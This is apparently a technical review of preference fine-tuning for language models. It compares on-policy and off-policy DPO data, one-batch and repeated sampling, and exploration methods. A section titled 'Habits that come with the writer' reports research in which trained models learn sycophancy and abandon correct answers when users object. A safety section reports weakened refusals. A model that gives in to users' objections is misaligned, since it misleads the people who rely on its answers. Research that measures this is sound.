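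On the other hand, sampling only from the model being trained can miss good answers that it rarely writes. If it gives a certain good answer 1% of the time, a pool of 64 samples has a 47% chance of containing it. At 0.01%, the chance is 0.6%. A stronger model may write that answer routinely, so using its responses can improve coverage of good answers.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested when a model's own samples matter, using tasks in which the reward depends only on length. In one task the shortest responses are best, although the reference policy rarely writes them. In another, the best length is the average one in the data. The paper compared offline DPO with an online version in which a reward model labelled the pairs. The online version learned faster and reached a better result when the shortest responses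 were best, but the two methods did about equally well when average-length responses were best. The reward model had learned from the same comparisons that offline DPO used, so the advantage did not come from extra preference labels.

This advantage depends on drawing fresh samples during training. As the model's responses get shorter, so do its next samples, and training can move in steps towards lengths that the reference policy almost never produced. A single batch from the reference policy provides only the first step. When the model rarely writes good answers, developers using offline DPO therefore have a reason to look for outside responses, even though repeated on-policy sampling would have the advantage in the same situation.

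The two responses in a pair may also differ more when other models write them. When Tajwar and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with DPO on responses from models of differing ability, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. When they trained Pythia 1.4B on a different dataset, both became less likely. They attribute the different results to the larger differences between paired responses in the Mistral data, although Mistral's larger size may also have helped.

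### Comparing writers on the same prompts

Huang and Goyal compared several writers using the same 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts and the same reward model. When a single writer produced all the responses, they paired the best and worst of five. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval scores, judged by GPT-4o mini.

| Writer of the responses | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
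| No DPO | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| The model itself | 22.4% | 22.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15.9% | 24.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.5% | 19.4% |
| One response each from Gemma and Mistral | 14.1% | 20.0% |

Llama 2 clearly did best when trained on its own responses. The smaller Llama 3.2 did slightly better here with Gemma's responses, but on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, it scored 18.9% with its own responses and 15.9% with Gemma's. The setup in the last row was at a disadvantage because it had two candidates per prompt instead of five.

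The quality of Gemma's responses cannot be the whole explanation, since the same responses added 10.4 points for one model and 3.3 for the other. Huang and Goyal suggest that it matters how much the two responses in a pair differ in log-probability under the model being trained. For Llama 3.2, this gap averaged 85 with Gemma's responses and 120 with its own. For Llama 2, it averaged 92 with Gemma's responses and 32 with its own.

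### Two rounds in four orders

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models for two rounds of DPO, using either on-policy or off-policy data in each round, and tried all four combinations. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback. For the on-policy pairs, the current model wrote two responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. PairRM, a ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both kinds of data, so a difference between labellers cannot explain the results.

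The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores as percentages. Llama 3 had already been trained with RLHF, while the other models had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

| Data | Llama 3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 | 5.41 | 1.81 |
| Off-policy | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 | 7.24 | 1.28 |
| On-policy | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 | 4.85 | 1.02 |
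| Off, then off | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 | 9.27 | 2.51 |
| Off, then on | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 | 7.65 | 2.01 |
| On, then off | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 | 7.08 | 2.79 |
| On, then on | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 | 5.75 | 2.21 |

Llama 3 did best with its own responses in both rounds. Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own responses after a round of training on other models' responses, compared with 5.6 when it trained on its own first. The round on other models' responses had also more than doubled the average length of its answers, from 824 to 1,903 characters, so its later samples included long answers that it had rarely written before.

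Sun and colleagues explain these results with two stages. In "preference injection", the model has learned little about what the labeller prefers and rarely writes responses the labeller would rate highly, so it benefits from varied outside pairs. In "preference fine-tuning", it already writes fairly good responses and benefits more from high-quality candidates, usually its own. On this account, Llama 3 starts in the second stage, Phi-2 stays in the first throughout, and a round of off-policy training moves Zephyr from the first to the second.

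They then had Llama 3 write pairs for Zephyr, to separate the effect of the data's properties from the effect of who wrote it. GPT-4 Turbo preferred these responses to UltraFeedback's chosen ones 59% of the time, but the two responses in each pair were similar, as they are in on-policy data. In the first round, training on Llama 3's pairs raised Zephyr only to 13.53%, about the same as training on its own samples. After an off-policy round, Llama 3's pairs raised it from 20.77% to 29.32%, compared with 23.77% for a second round on UltraFeedback. Better responses were therefore not enough in the first round, when Zephyr seems to have needed pairs with more contrast.

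### Testing which data to use

Sun and colleagues propose a boundary test to find out which stage a model is in. For each of 2,000 prompts, the test takes two responses from the current model and two from the off-policy dataset. PairRM compares each model response with each dataset response, which gives four comparisons per prompt. If the model's responses win more than half of the comparisons, the developer should use on-policy data. The test takes about 3% as much compute as one pass through the training data.

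The derivation assumes that candidate responses should come from an ideal distribution, in which a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. A model counts as closer to this ideal when its probabilities rank responses in the same order as the labeller does. Each model tested gave its own responses a higher probability than the dataset's in at least 84% of comparisons, so Sun and colleagues simplify the measure of agreement to a count of how often the labeller prefers the model's response to the dataset's. The assumption about the ideal distribution is the weak point, because DPO does not require candidates to come from it.

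Before DPO, the model's own responses beat the dataset's in 62% of comparisons for Llama 3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. (The paper's formula gives the dataset's share of wins, but its results and thresholds make sense only as the model's share.) After an off-policy round, Zephyr's share rose to 66%, so the test correctly indicated switching to on-policy data.

The test picked the better data in eight of nine cases across the three main models, and in all six cases for Qwen and Pythia. These results support the test less than they seem to, because four of the five models stayed on the same side of the boundary throughout. Only Zephyr crossed it, and the one wrong prediction was for Zephyr. After an on-policy round, Zephyr's own responses won 58% of matches, so the test favoured on-policy data, but off-policy data then added 8.5 points and on-policy data only 5.5. Sun and colleagues attribute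 this to the poor quality of Zephyr's samples, which beat the dataset's responses only 46% of the time in a separate length-controlled comparison. But the test is meant to compare quality, so the error seems to come from PairRM's judgements.

The Phi-2 results are weak evidence either way, because the scores range from 4.2% to 6.4%, and with 805 prompts, a score near 5% has a standard error of up to about 0.8 points.

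The comparison was also uneven. Each UltraFeedback pair contained the response GPT-4 had scored highest of four and a random one of the other three, while each on-policy pair contained two unselected samples. Generating more candidates and selecting among them would probably produce better on-policy pairs. The second off-policy round also appears to have reused the pairs from the first, which would make off-policy data look less useful later in training. In all five models, off-policy data added more in the second round if the first had been on-policy.

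The results support the simpler conclusion that a model's own samples work well when it already answers well and poorly when it does not. Only the Zephyr results are evidence of a switch between two distinct stages. The order that suited Zephyr can also lower performance. When Sun and colleagues replaced the DPO loss with a hinge loss, Llama 3 scored 28.9% after an off-policy round but only 12.7% after the on-policy round that followed, although on-policy data was the right choice according to the test.

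### Mixing the model's responses with others

Developers can also combine sources. Pan and colleagues took UltraFeedback data and mixed in pairs whose rejected responses came from the model being trained, Tülu 3 8B SFT. The average quality of the chosen responses stayed the same. Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores were:

| Chosen responses | No on-policy data | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 34.5% | 39.4% | 39.2% |
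| Low quality | 25.8% | 27.7% | 27.4% |

A small share of the model's own responses helped much more when the chosen responses were good. With high-quality chosen responses and 10% on-policy data, the score on grade-school maths rose from 80.8% to 82.2%, but the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 58.6% to 56.7%. The choice of baseline also makes the AlpacaEval gain look larger, since pairing the same chosen responses with the worst outside responses scored 36.5% without any on-policy data.

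*Tulu 3* (2024) describes a larger mixture for an open family of models. For each prompt, the developers picked four models at random from a pool, and GPT-4o rated the responses for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The developers then paired the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one. For prompts reused from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 19,444 pairs included a response from the SFT model, and 96,911 came entirely from other models.

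The developers compared datasets built from the same prompts and found that average performance was higher when the data included the SFT model's responses than when other models wrote every response. "On-policy" here means that the SFT model wrote one of the two responses, so the test does not show whether it should write both. The developers also took prompts from three public datasets, including UltraFeedback, and regenerated the responses and labels with their own pipeline. The new versions worked better than the originals, but the improvement could have come from the newer models that wrote the responses, the newer judge, or both.

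A pool of responses from other models becomes less useful as the model being trained becomes more capable than the models that wrote them. The final Tülu 3 mixture beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.3 points for the 70-billion-parameter one. The developers suspect that the gain was larger for the 70-billion-parameter model because most of UltraFeedback's responses came from weaker models.

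The reasoning models in *Olmo 3* (2025) were trained on preference pairs written entirely by two Qwen 3 models, one larger than the other. The developers chose this approach, called delta learning, because further supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's answers had made their own model worse. There were also too few open models that show their reasoning to build a varied pool.

DPO on these pairs raised the 7-billion-parameter model's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 43.9% to 50.6%, and its score on the AIME 2025 maths competition from 57.6% to 62.7%. One measure of instruction following fell from 77.9% to 75.9%. A model can therefore improve without any of its own samples, but these figures do not show whether its own samples would have worked better. For the Olmo 3 models that answer without long reasoning, the developers added pairs from a varied pool with an LLM judge, and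 reported that the two kinds of data had complementary benefits.

### Habits that come with the writer

A model trained on responses it didn't write can pick up habits that nobody meant to teach. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models give up a correct answer when a user objects, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, followed by 11 different objections. Olmo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO.

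Qwen 3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses, gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen 3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. Training Olmo on these pairs alone raised its rate to 35%, and swapping the labels reduced it to 0.6%. Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on pairs from different writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates. This fits Pan and colleagues' formula, in which DPO learns the ratio between the distributions of chosen and rejected responses.

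The habit is hard to filter out because the data contains almost no examples of it. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model wrongly giving in. Removing up to 60,000 pairs that a detection method had flagged made little difference.

The habit spread less when the pairs came from a pool of models whose responses were rated by a judge. Training Olmo only on such pairs raised the rate less than half as much as training on the full dataset. The original Tülu 3 pairs, which were also made this way, slightly reduced the rate. When Blank and colleagues regenerated the responses with the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled.

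Blank and colleagues did not test pairs in which the model being trained wrote both responses. The model can't learn differences between writers from such pairs, so a habit should spread mainly when the scorer favours it.

### Safety training

In *More is Less* (2025) by Wang, Chen and colleagues, the choice of writer affected safety much more than general benchmark scores. They fine-tuned six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on general and safety data, then ran DPO on 10,000 prompts with pairs from different sources. With general prompts, a model's average score on five multiple-choice benchmarks varied by at most two points between sources. This is almost no difference, although the paper's abstract says multi-model data improves general performance.

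In the experiment with safety prompts, each model answered 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and an answer rated 5 counted as a failure. A second measure counted answers without standard refusal phrases. The table shows the published results averaged over the six models.

| Pairs | Rated 5 for harm | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own best and worst | 14% | 54% |
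| Best and worst from 11 models | 22% | 36% |
| Best and worst from 6 similar-sized models | 28% | 63% |
| Original pairs, labelled by people | 26% | 74% |
| GPT-4o chosen, own response rejected | 54% | 77% |
| Larger model chosen, own response rejected | 55% | 85% |
| Response preferred by people chosen, own response rejected | 57% | 86% |

GPT-4o rated every model safest after training on its own responses. It is less clear whether multi-model data weakens refusals. For five of the six models, training on pairs from all 11 models led to more answers with refusal phrases than training on the model's own pairs, and for the sixth the number was the same. Some models trained on their own samples may have given harmless answers without formally refusing. The last row is not evidence about human writing, because people only chose between responses written by other models.

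Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to pairs that are too easy to tell apart. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses and the model wrote the rejected ones, a simple linear classifier separated them almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps. They argue that the model learned superficial differences in style instead of what makes an answer safe, but they could not identify which differences were responsible. For the pairs in the last row of the table, the failure rate was 51% originally, 49% after they matched the lengths of the responses, 60% after they removed formatting marks, and 53% after they matched how relevant the responses were to the prompt.

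The labelling rule may be a simpler cause. In the last three rows, no scorer checked which response was safer, and the model's own response was always the rejected one. These models had already received safety training, so many of their responses to harmful requests were probably refusals. Always rejecting those responses would train a model to refuse less, even when the outside response was no safer. In the rows where a reward model chose the best and worst responses from a pool, the failure rate was about half as high.

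## Is one batch enough, or should sampling be repeated in rounds?

Training on one batch improves a model, but sampling again during training usually improves it more, even without new human labels. The model that generates the responses doesn't have to be fully up to date. In one test on maths problems, refreshing it every 100 training steps worked as well as refreshing it at every step. But errors in the scorer and losses of variety can build up from one round to the next.

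### How a batch goes stale

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2024) distinguishes two kinds of mismatch between the responses and the policy being trained. One exists from the start, when a different model wrote the responses, and the other develops as training changes the policy.

Suppose the reference policy's summaries often miss the main point, and training on the pairs makes the model include it. If the model then starts to pad its summaries, which the reference policy rarely did, the batch contains almost no pairs that discourage it.

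The mismatch can grow very large during training. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the trained models finished 23 to 35 nats from the reference policy. At 23 nats, a typical response from the trained model is about 10 billion times (e^23) as probable under that model as under the reference. A batch drawn from the reference would almost certainly not contain that response, so further improvement depends on how well the model generalises from older responses.

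### From one batch to fresh pairs at every step

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the options by s, the number of training steps between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Offline DPO never refreshes this model, and online DPO refreshes it at every step (s = 1). Iterative DPO usually has a few rounds, each with its own large batch. Semi-online DPO refreshes the model more often, for example every 10 or 100 steps. *SVSR* (2026) uses a semi-online scheme for a model that reasons about images, on the grounds that a static dataset stops reflecting the model's current weaknesses.

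A developer can add rounds without generating more responses by dividing the same prompts among them. The added difficulty is mainly coordination. With one batch, the developer generates and labels everything, shuts down the generator and the scorer, and then trains. With s = 1, both have to run throughout training, and the developer has to update the generator's weights after every step. A larger s makes this easier because the generator can answer all the prompts for the next s steps in parallel.

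Labelling also has to keep pace with sampling, which in practice means using a scorer instead of people. In Guo and colleagues' experiment on summaries, online DPO overtook offline DPO after about 4,000 steps. At 128 pairs per step, the labeller had made about 512,000 judgements by then.

### Fresh pairs with a different labeller

Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, in both ways. Offline DPO used existing human comparisons. Online DPO sampled two responses from the current model and asked PaLM 2-L, a much larger model, which was better. Human raters then compared the best model of each kind:

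| Task | Online better | Tie | Offline better |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries | 64% | 29% | 8% |
| Helpfulness | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| Harmlessness | 60% | 36% | 4% |

On TL;DR, the offline model's win rate against the SFT model dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while the online model's kept rising. The online model wrote longer summaries, but raters also scored it higher when comparing summaries of similar length.

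The experiment changed the labeller as well as the sampling, and the result depended heavily on the labeller. With PaLM 2-L as labeller, Gemini Pro judged the online model better than the offline one on 82% of TL;DR prompts. This fell to 47% with the smaller PaLM 2-S and 36% with PaLM 2-XS, so fresh samples with poor labels were worse than old samples with human labels.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports a similar problem when the labeller isn't updated as the policy changes. Qwen2.5-3B did better when trained on a fixed batch than on fresh pairs, both labelled by a weak model that had learned from data like the fixed batch.

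### The gap when both methods have the same labels

A fairer test gives both methods the same comparisons. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used an 11-billion-parameter gold model to label the pairs in four public datasets. The offline method trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on these pairs. The online method trained a preference model of the same size on them, then used it to label new responses from the policy. Both methods used the IPO loss.

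Tang and colleagues compared the policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. The online method generally did better at any given divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, although the difference was smaller on two of them. They had tuned the offline method more. Both methods eventually over-optimised.

The preference model contained no information beyond the offline pairs, so the online method's advantage needs an explanation. One possibility is coverage, since the online method trains on responses from many versions of the policy. To test this, they saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. In random order, the same pairs were little better than ordinary offline data, except on the Chatbot Arena dataset, where they came close to the online result. A small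 amount of shuffling did not hurt performance.

It seems, then, that a pair is most useful at about the stage of training when the model would have written its responses. This makes sense for a loss that lowers the probability of rejected responses, because lowering the probability of a response the model never writes has little direct effect. Tang and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on only the better response of each pair. With that loss, shuffled pairs worked about as well as the online method, so the order of the pairs seems to matter less when training doesn't use the rejected responses.

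Another possible explanation is that the offline responses were too poor. Tang and colleagues tested this by having the final online policy write both responses in every pair and the gold model label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the SFT model. Pan and colleagues found that better chosen responses help, but in Tang and colleagues' pairs the rejected responses were about as good as the chosen ones, and both were far from what the SFT model would write. The two datasets that harmed Geng and colleagues' model had the same features.

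Pairs worked better when one response came from the SFT model and the other from an early stage of the online run. A developer who can sample only one batch should therefore include responses close to those of the starting model.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether accuracy at judging pairs or policy size explained the gap. The preference model judged pairs more accurately than the offline policies. Its accuracy on its training data was 70% to 90%, while theirs peaked at about 70%. But among offline policies, this accuracy hardly correlated with response quality. Increasing policy size to 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap only slowly.

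### How often to refresh

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on maths problems with an automatic answer checker, and separately on chat prompts with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives accuracy on two maths tests and the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score.

| Generator refreshed | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% |
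| Never | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | – |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% |
| Every 5 steps | – | – | 78.7% |
| Every step | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% |

All the refreshed versions did about equally well on maths. They also matched GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, which scored 58.1% on Math500 and 75.2% on AlpacaEval 2. With 64 prompts per step, a refresh every 100 steps means generating responses to 6,400 prompts at a time, so each interval amounts to a small run of offline DPO. The experiments did not include longer intervals, so it is unclear whether two or three large rounds would capture most of the gain.

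The maths runs differed in more than how often the generator was refreshed, because the semi-online and online runs also refreshed the reference policy while the offline run kept the original one. The chat runs all kept a fixed reference, and the gap between offline and the other runs was much larger than in maths. Chat training was too unstable with intervals of 100 steps between refreshes, since one pass through the 1,000 prompts took only 32 steps.

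Answers grew longer during semi-online and online training, so some of the chat gain may reflect the reward model's bias toward long answers. AlpacaEval's length correction removes only part of this effect. Online training on chat prompts also reduced Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, which a chat benchmark would not detect.

### How much comes from the separate preference model?

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attribute part of the advantage of repeated rounds to the preference model rather than to the fresh samples. They trained Pythia 2.8B on dialogue prompts, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model to provide the labels and evaluate the results. For iterative DPO, they trained a preference model on the original pairs and used it to label new responses in three rounds.

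They also tested an offline method, DP3O, which trains on the original pairs but softens the labels. If the preference model gives the chosen response only a 60% chance of winning, DP3O moves the training target from 100% towards 60%. The last column of the table shows the results when Zhang and colleagues reversed 45% of the original labels at random.

| Method | Wins against SFT model | Wins against dataset's chosen responses | Training time | Wins against SFT model, 45% of labels reversed |
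|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 78.6% | 47.9% | 0.92 hours | 52.1% |
| DP3O | 82.7% | 53.2% | 1.55 hours | 54.2% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 53.0% | 29.5% | – | 24.4% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 78.0% | 45.7% | – | 18.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 84.3% | 61.1% | 2.67 hours | 16.8% |

Softer labels closed most of the gap in the first comparison and less than half of it in the second, without any new responses. But the preference model cannot be the whole explanation, because in Tang and colleagues' shuffling test a preference model had labelled every pair, and the offline policy still performed much worse than the online one on most datasets.

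Iterative DPO was ahead only after its third round. Each round typically uses a third of the prompts, which may be why the first round achieved so little.

With 45% of the labels reversed, offline DPO learned almost nothing, but iterative DPO made the model worse than before training, and worse again in each round. The preference model had learned mostly noise, so each round trained the policy further towards the preference model's mistakes. With 30% reversed, the third round of iterative DPO still scored slightly higher than offline DPO, at 67.2% to 66.0%. Repeated rounds therefore worked with a fairly poor preference model, but not with one that was close to guessing.

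### When each round reinforces the last

Even with a perfect scorer, repeated rounds can make a model's output too narrow or stop it from settling. Chen and colleagues study this with two settings. The first, λ, is the share of sampled responses that come from the current policy, with the rest coming from a fixed source. The second, α, controls how far the reference policy follows the current policy. At α = 0 the reference never changes, and at α = 1 the latest model replaces it in every round. For IPO, each round gives:

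π_(t+1) ∝ π_t^α · π_ref^(1−α) · exp(Pμ_t/β), where μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)π_0

P is the table of win rates between responses, and π_0 is the fixed source.

A small calculation with DPO shows how the output narrows. Suppose preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, three responses have rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and β is 0.1. People then prefer A to C only 55% of the time. The ideal DPO solution multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β), which is 7.39 for A, 2.72 for B and 1 for C. If the latest model becomes the reference in every round, these factors apply again each time:

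| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Round 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Round 2 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Round 3 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |

Three rounds have the same effect as one round with β = 0.033. After the third round, both samples in a pair are A 90% of the time, so most new pairs contain nothing to compare. With a fixed reference, the probabilities would stay at their round 1 values no matter how many rounds followed.

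The changing reference is the cause in this example, because under Bradley–Terry preferences the ideal solution does not depend on which responses the developer samples. Partial refreshing has a milder effect. The rounds converge to the policy that a single round with strength β(1 − α) would produce. For example, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1 eventually give the same policy as a single round with β = 0.01.

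Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for IPO under a slightly stricter form of strong transitivity. At α = 1, the policy collapses, putting all its probability on the best response. At α < 1, it keeps some variety but can come arbitrarily close to collapse as λ/(β(1 − α)) grows. Starting from a more varied reference does not prevent this.

Collapse may be acceptable when a prompt has one right answer, but it is a problem when many answers are good or when the top response ranks first only because of a scoring error.

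Cyclic preferences cause a different failure. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 60% of the time. As the policy shifts towards one response, the response that beats it becomes more attractive, so the policy can go round in circles. Writing a for the margin over 50%, here 0.1, Chen and colleagues show that an even split between the three responses is unstable when:

- for IPO, α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1;
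- for DPO, α² + 16a²λ²/(3β²) > 1.

With β = 0.1, a fixed reference and only the model's own samples, the left side is 0.33 for IPO and 5.3 for DPO, so IPO settles but DPO does not. DPO's value is 16 times as large because DPO turns win rates into rewards, and near 50% a small change in win rate changes the reward by four times as much. Taking more than 57% of the samples from the fixed source would make the even split stable for DPO too. If the latest model always becomes the reference, using any of its own samples makes the even split unstable under either method.

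IPO is guaranteed to converge from any starting point if α + λ‖P − ½‖/(2β) < 1, where the norm measures how far preferences are from even. In the example with a fixed reference, the left side is 0.87. The norm can grow with the number of responses, so the condition is hard to meet for a language model. The guarantee for DPO is stricter. With three responses, β = 0.1 and a fixed reference, the guarantee requires the model's own samples to make up less than 0.3% of the total. Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the process may well be stable when they aren't met.

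Chen and colleagues simulated 3,000 rounds on their four-response HelpSteer tables, without training a language model. Increasing α and λ/β made oscillations larger for the cyclic tables, although not every table oscillated, and drove variety close to zero for the strongly transitive ones. One example oscillated at α = 0.45 and λ/β = 8, which corresponds to fully on-policy sampling with an ordinary β of 0.125. Most real projects stop after a few rounds, so the early speed of collapse matters more than the eventual limit.

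Some of the same narrowing occurs in real training. In Lanchantin and colleagues' semi-online and online maths runs, the model's next-token choices became much less varied, and adding a reward for variety did not reliably prevent this. However, online maths training was more likely to collapse into very short answers when the reference was fixed, and refreshing the reference made training more stable, so their results do not support a simple rule to keep it fixed. Chen and colleagues' model leaves out this instability because it assumes each round reaches its ideal solution.

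### What one batch gives up and what it saves

A developer who samples only one batch cannot use later rounds to correct faults that appear only during training, or to work towards good responses in stages. Those rounds can use ordinary sampling or add a bonus for unfamiliar responses.

In return, offline training is faster and easier to control. In Zhang and colleagues' test, offline DPO took about a third as long as three rounds. The developer can inspect the pairs before training and remove bad ones. The remaining pairs can be reused to compare several values of β, whereas online training generates a new dataset for every setting. Offline training saves more when each response is expensive to produce. *OffSeeker* (2026) chose offline DPO for a research agent because online reinforcement learning is expensive, and trained on about 21,000 pairs.

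A few fixed batches are a reasonable compromise when the scorer is reliable. Xiong and colleagues' multi-step method used this approach and performed nearly as well as their hybrid method, without new gold labels. The first batch can come from other models, as it did in Zephyr's best run.

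## Does it help to seek out uncertain or unusual responses?

Seeking out uncertain responses can help if a labeller judges them and later rounds of training use the labels. In tests with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, methods that do this scored 1.5 to 5.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than repeated rounds of ordinary DPO. But when the data is fixed, in theory it is better to distrust responses whose quality is uncertain. Using uncertainty to choose which pairs to label has not reliably beaten choosing them at random.

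### How ordinary sampling misses good responses

A model trained in repeated rounds can gradually move towards responses that the reference policy almost never produces, as in Tajwar and colleagues' length experiments. This works when the responses at each step receive better labels than those before. It can fail when a good response is rare and no similar responses lead to it.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, an ordinary one with reward 0 and an excellent one with reward 1. The reference policy writes the excellent one about once in 22,000 attempts (a probability of e^(−10)), and β is 0.05. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the excellent response by e^20, so it would write that response more than 99.9% of the time. But 1,000 pairs sampled from the reference policy have only a 9% chance of including it. Until it appears, every pair contains two copies of the ordinary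 response, so DPO learns nothing and the next round samples from the same policy.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that online DPO can get stuck in this way. In their two-response problem, online DPO has a fixed chance of staying well short of the optimum until it has collected more than ½ · e^(1/(8β)) comparisons. That is about 134,000 for β = 0.01 but fewer than two for β = 0.1, so the result matters mainly when β is very small compared with the range of rewards. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* for a method that does not assume Bradley–Terry preferences.

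### Exploring with a second policy

The usual remedy is optimism: favouring responses whose reward could still turn out to be high. Suppose past comparisons put response A's reward between 0.55 and 0.65, and response B's between −0.1 and 0.9. An optimistic method tries B, although its estimated reward is only 0.4. The method then either finds that B is better or learns from the label that B is bad and stops trying it.

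Optimism requires a measure of uncertainty. Xiong and colleagues base theirs on how past pairs differed, using a matrix like the one that determines precision with limited data:

Σ = λI + sum over past pairs of (φ₁ − φ₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the feature vectors of the two responses, and λI is a small term that keeps the matrix invertible. For a new pair with feature difference v, the uncertainty about the reward gap is proportional to √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). If past pairs often differed in length but rarely in tone, Σ might have diagonal entries of 100 for length and 4 for tone, with zeros elsewhere. The uncertainty is then 0.1 for a new pair that differs only by one unit in length, and 0.5 for a pair that differs only by one unit in tone.

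Xiong and colleagues draw the two responses in each new pair from different policies. The main policy is the best one according to the current reward estimate. The other policy, called the enhancer, maximises uncertainty relative to the main policy, within this limit:

β · KL(enhancer ‖ main policy) ≤ uncertainty

The limit allows the enhancer to move further from the main policy only if the comparison would provide more information. Without this limit, the enhancer could start producing strange text simply because it is novel.

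If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, this method comes within ε of the best objective value after roughly d²/ε² comparisons, even without a good initial dataset. If the existing data covers the important differences between the optimal policy and the reference policy, the reference policy can replace the enhancer. Xiong and colleagues' hybrid experiment used that simpler version, so its gains over offline DPO are not evidence that the enhancer helps.

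There is no exact way to find the most uncertain policy for a neural network. Xiong and colleagues list simpler substitutes, such as a checkpoint from another stage of training (used for Claude), a different sampling temperature (used for Llama 2), and best-of-N. These add variety without measuring uncertainty. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 can raise a next token's probability from 1% to 4.5%, whether the token leads to an unexplored answer or a familiar mistake. Best-of-N favours responses that the scorer already rates highly.

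In *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, Jia (2026) trained an enhancer for Llama 2 7B and used GPT-4 to label the pairs. After 300 rounds, the method averaged 57.1% on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 50.8% for online DPO. Removing the enhancer lowered final accuracy on the four benchmarks used for this test. Accuracy fell further when Jia removed the part of the method that trains the policy against an unfavourable estimate of the reward, so caution during training contributed more than exploration during sampling.

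### Adding optimism to the loss

Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, needs no separate estimate of uncertainty. Each pair contains one response from the current policy and one, ỹ, from the reference policy. Training minimises:

sum of the DPO losses + α · sum of log π_θ(ỹ|x)

The added term lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses, whether they won or lost their comparisons. The setting α controls how strongly it does so.

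XPO's extra term matters most when different policies have the same DPO loss. For example, a policy that gives two compared responses probabilities of 60% and 30% has the same loss as one that gives them 2% and 1%, because the ratio is the same. The term favours the second policy, so the next round samples mostly unfamiliar responses.

This is a form of optimism because of how rewards are linked to policies. The reward of ỹ is β log[π*(ỹ|x) / π_ref(ỹ|x)] + β log Z(x), where β log Z(x) is the highest value of the KL-regularised objective that any policy can reach on the prompt. If the reward of ỹ is held fixed, lowering its probability raises β log Z(x). A policy that makes ordinary responses unlikely therefore corresponds to a reward estimate under which much better responses exist.

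XPO comes within ε of the best objective value after a number of comparisons that grows with C/ε², where C measures how well a single, ideal sampling distribution could cover all the policies under consideration. C can be small even if the reference policy covers them badly, and it is at most 2 when there are only two possible responses. The number of comparisons also grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the proof assumes that training finds the global minimum of a loss that may have many local minima.

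Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) arrived at nearly the same loss for SELM, the method in *Self-Exploring Language Models*. They started from ordinary reward modelling and added a bonus for reward estimates under which some response would score very high. In each round, the latest model writes one new response per prompt. A ranking model compares it with two existing responses from UltraFeedback, and training uses the best and worst of the three. For a theoretical version closer to XPO, they prove that the total shortfall over T rounds grows only with √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

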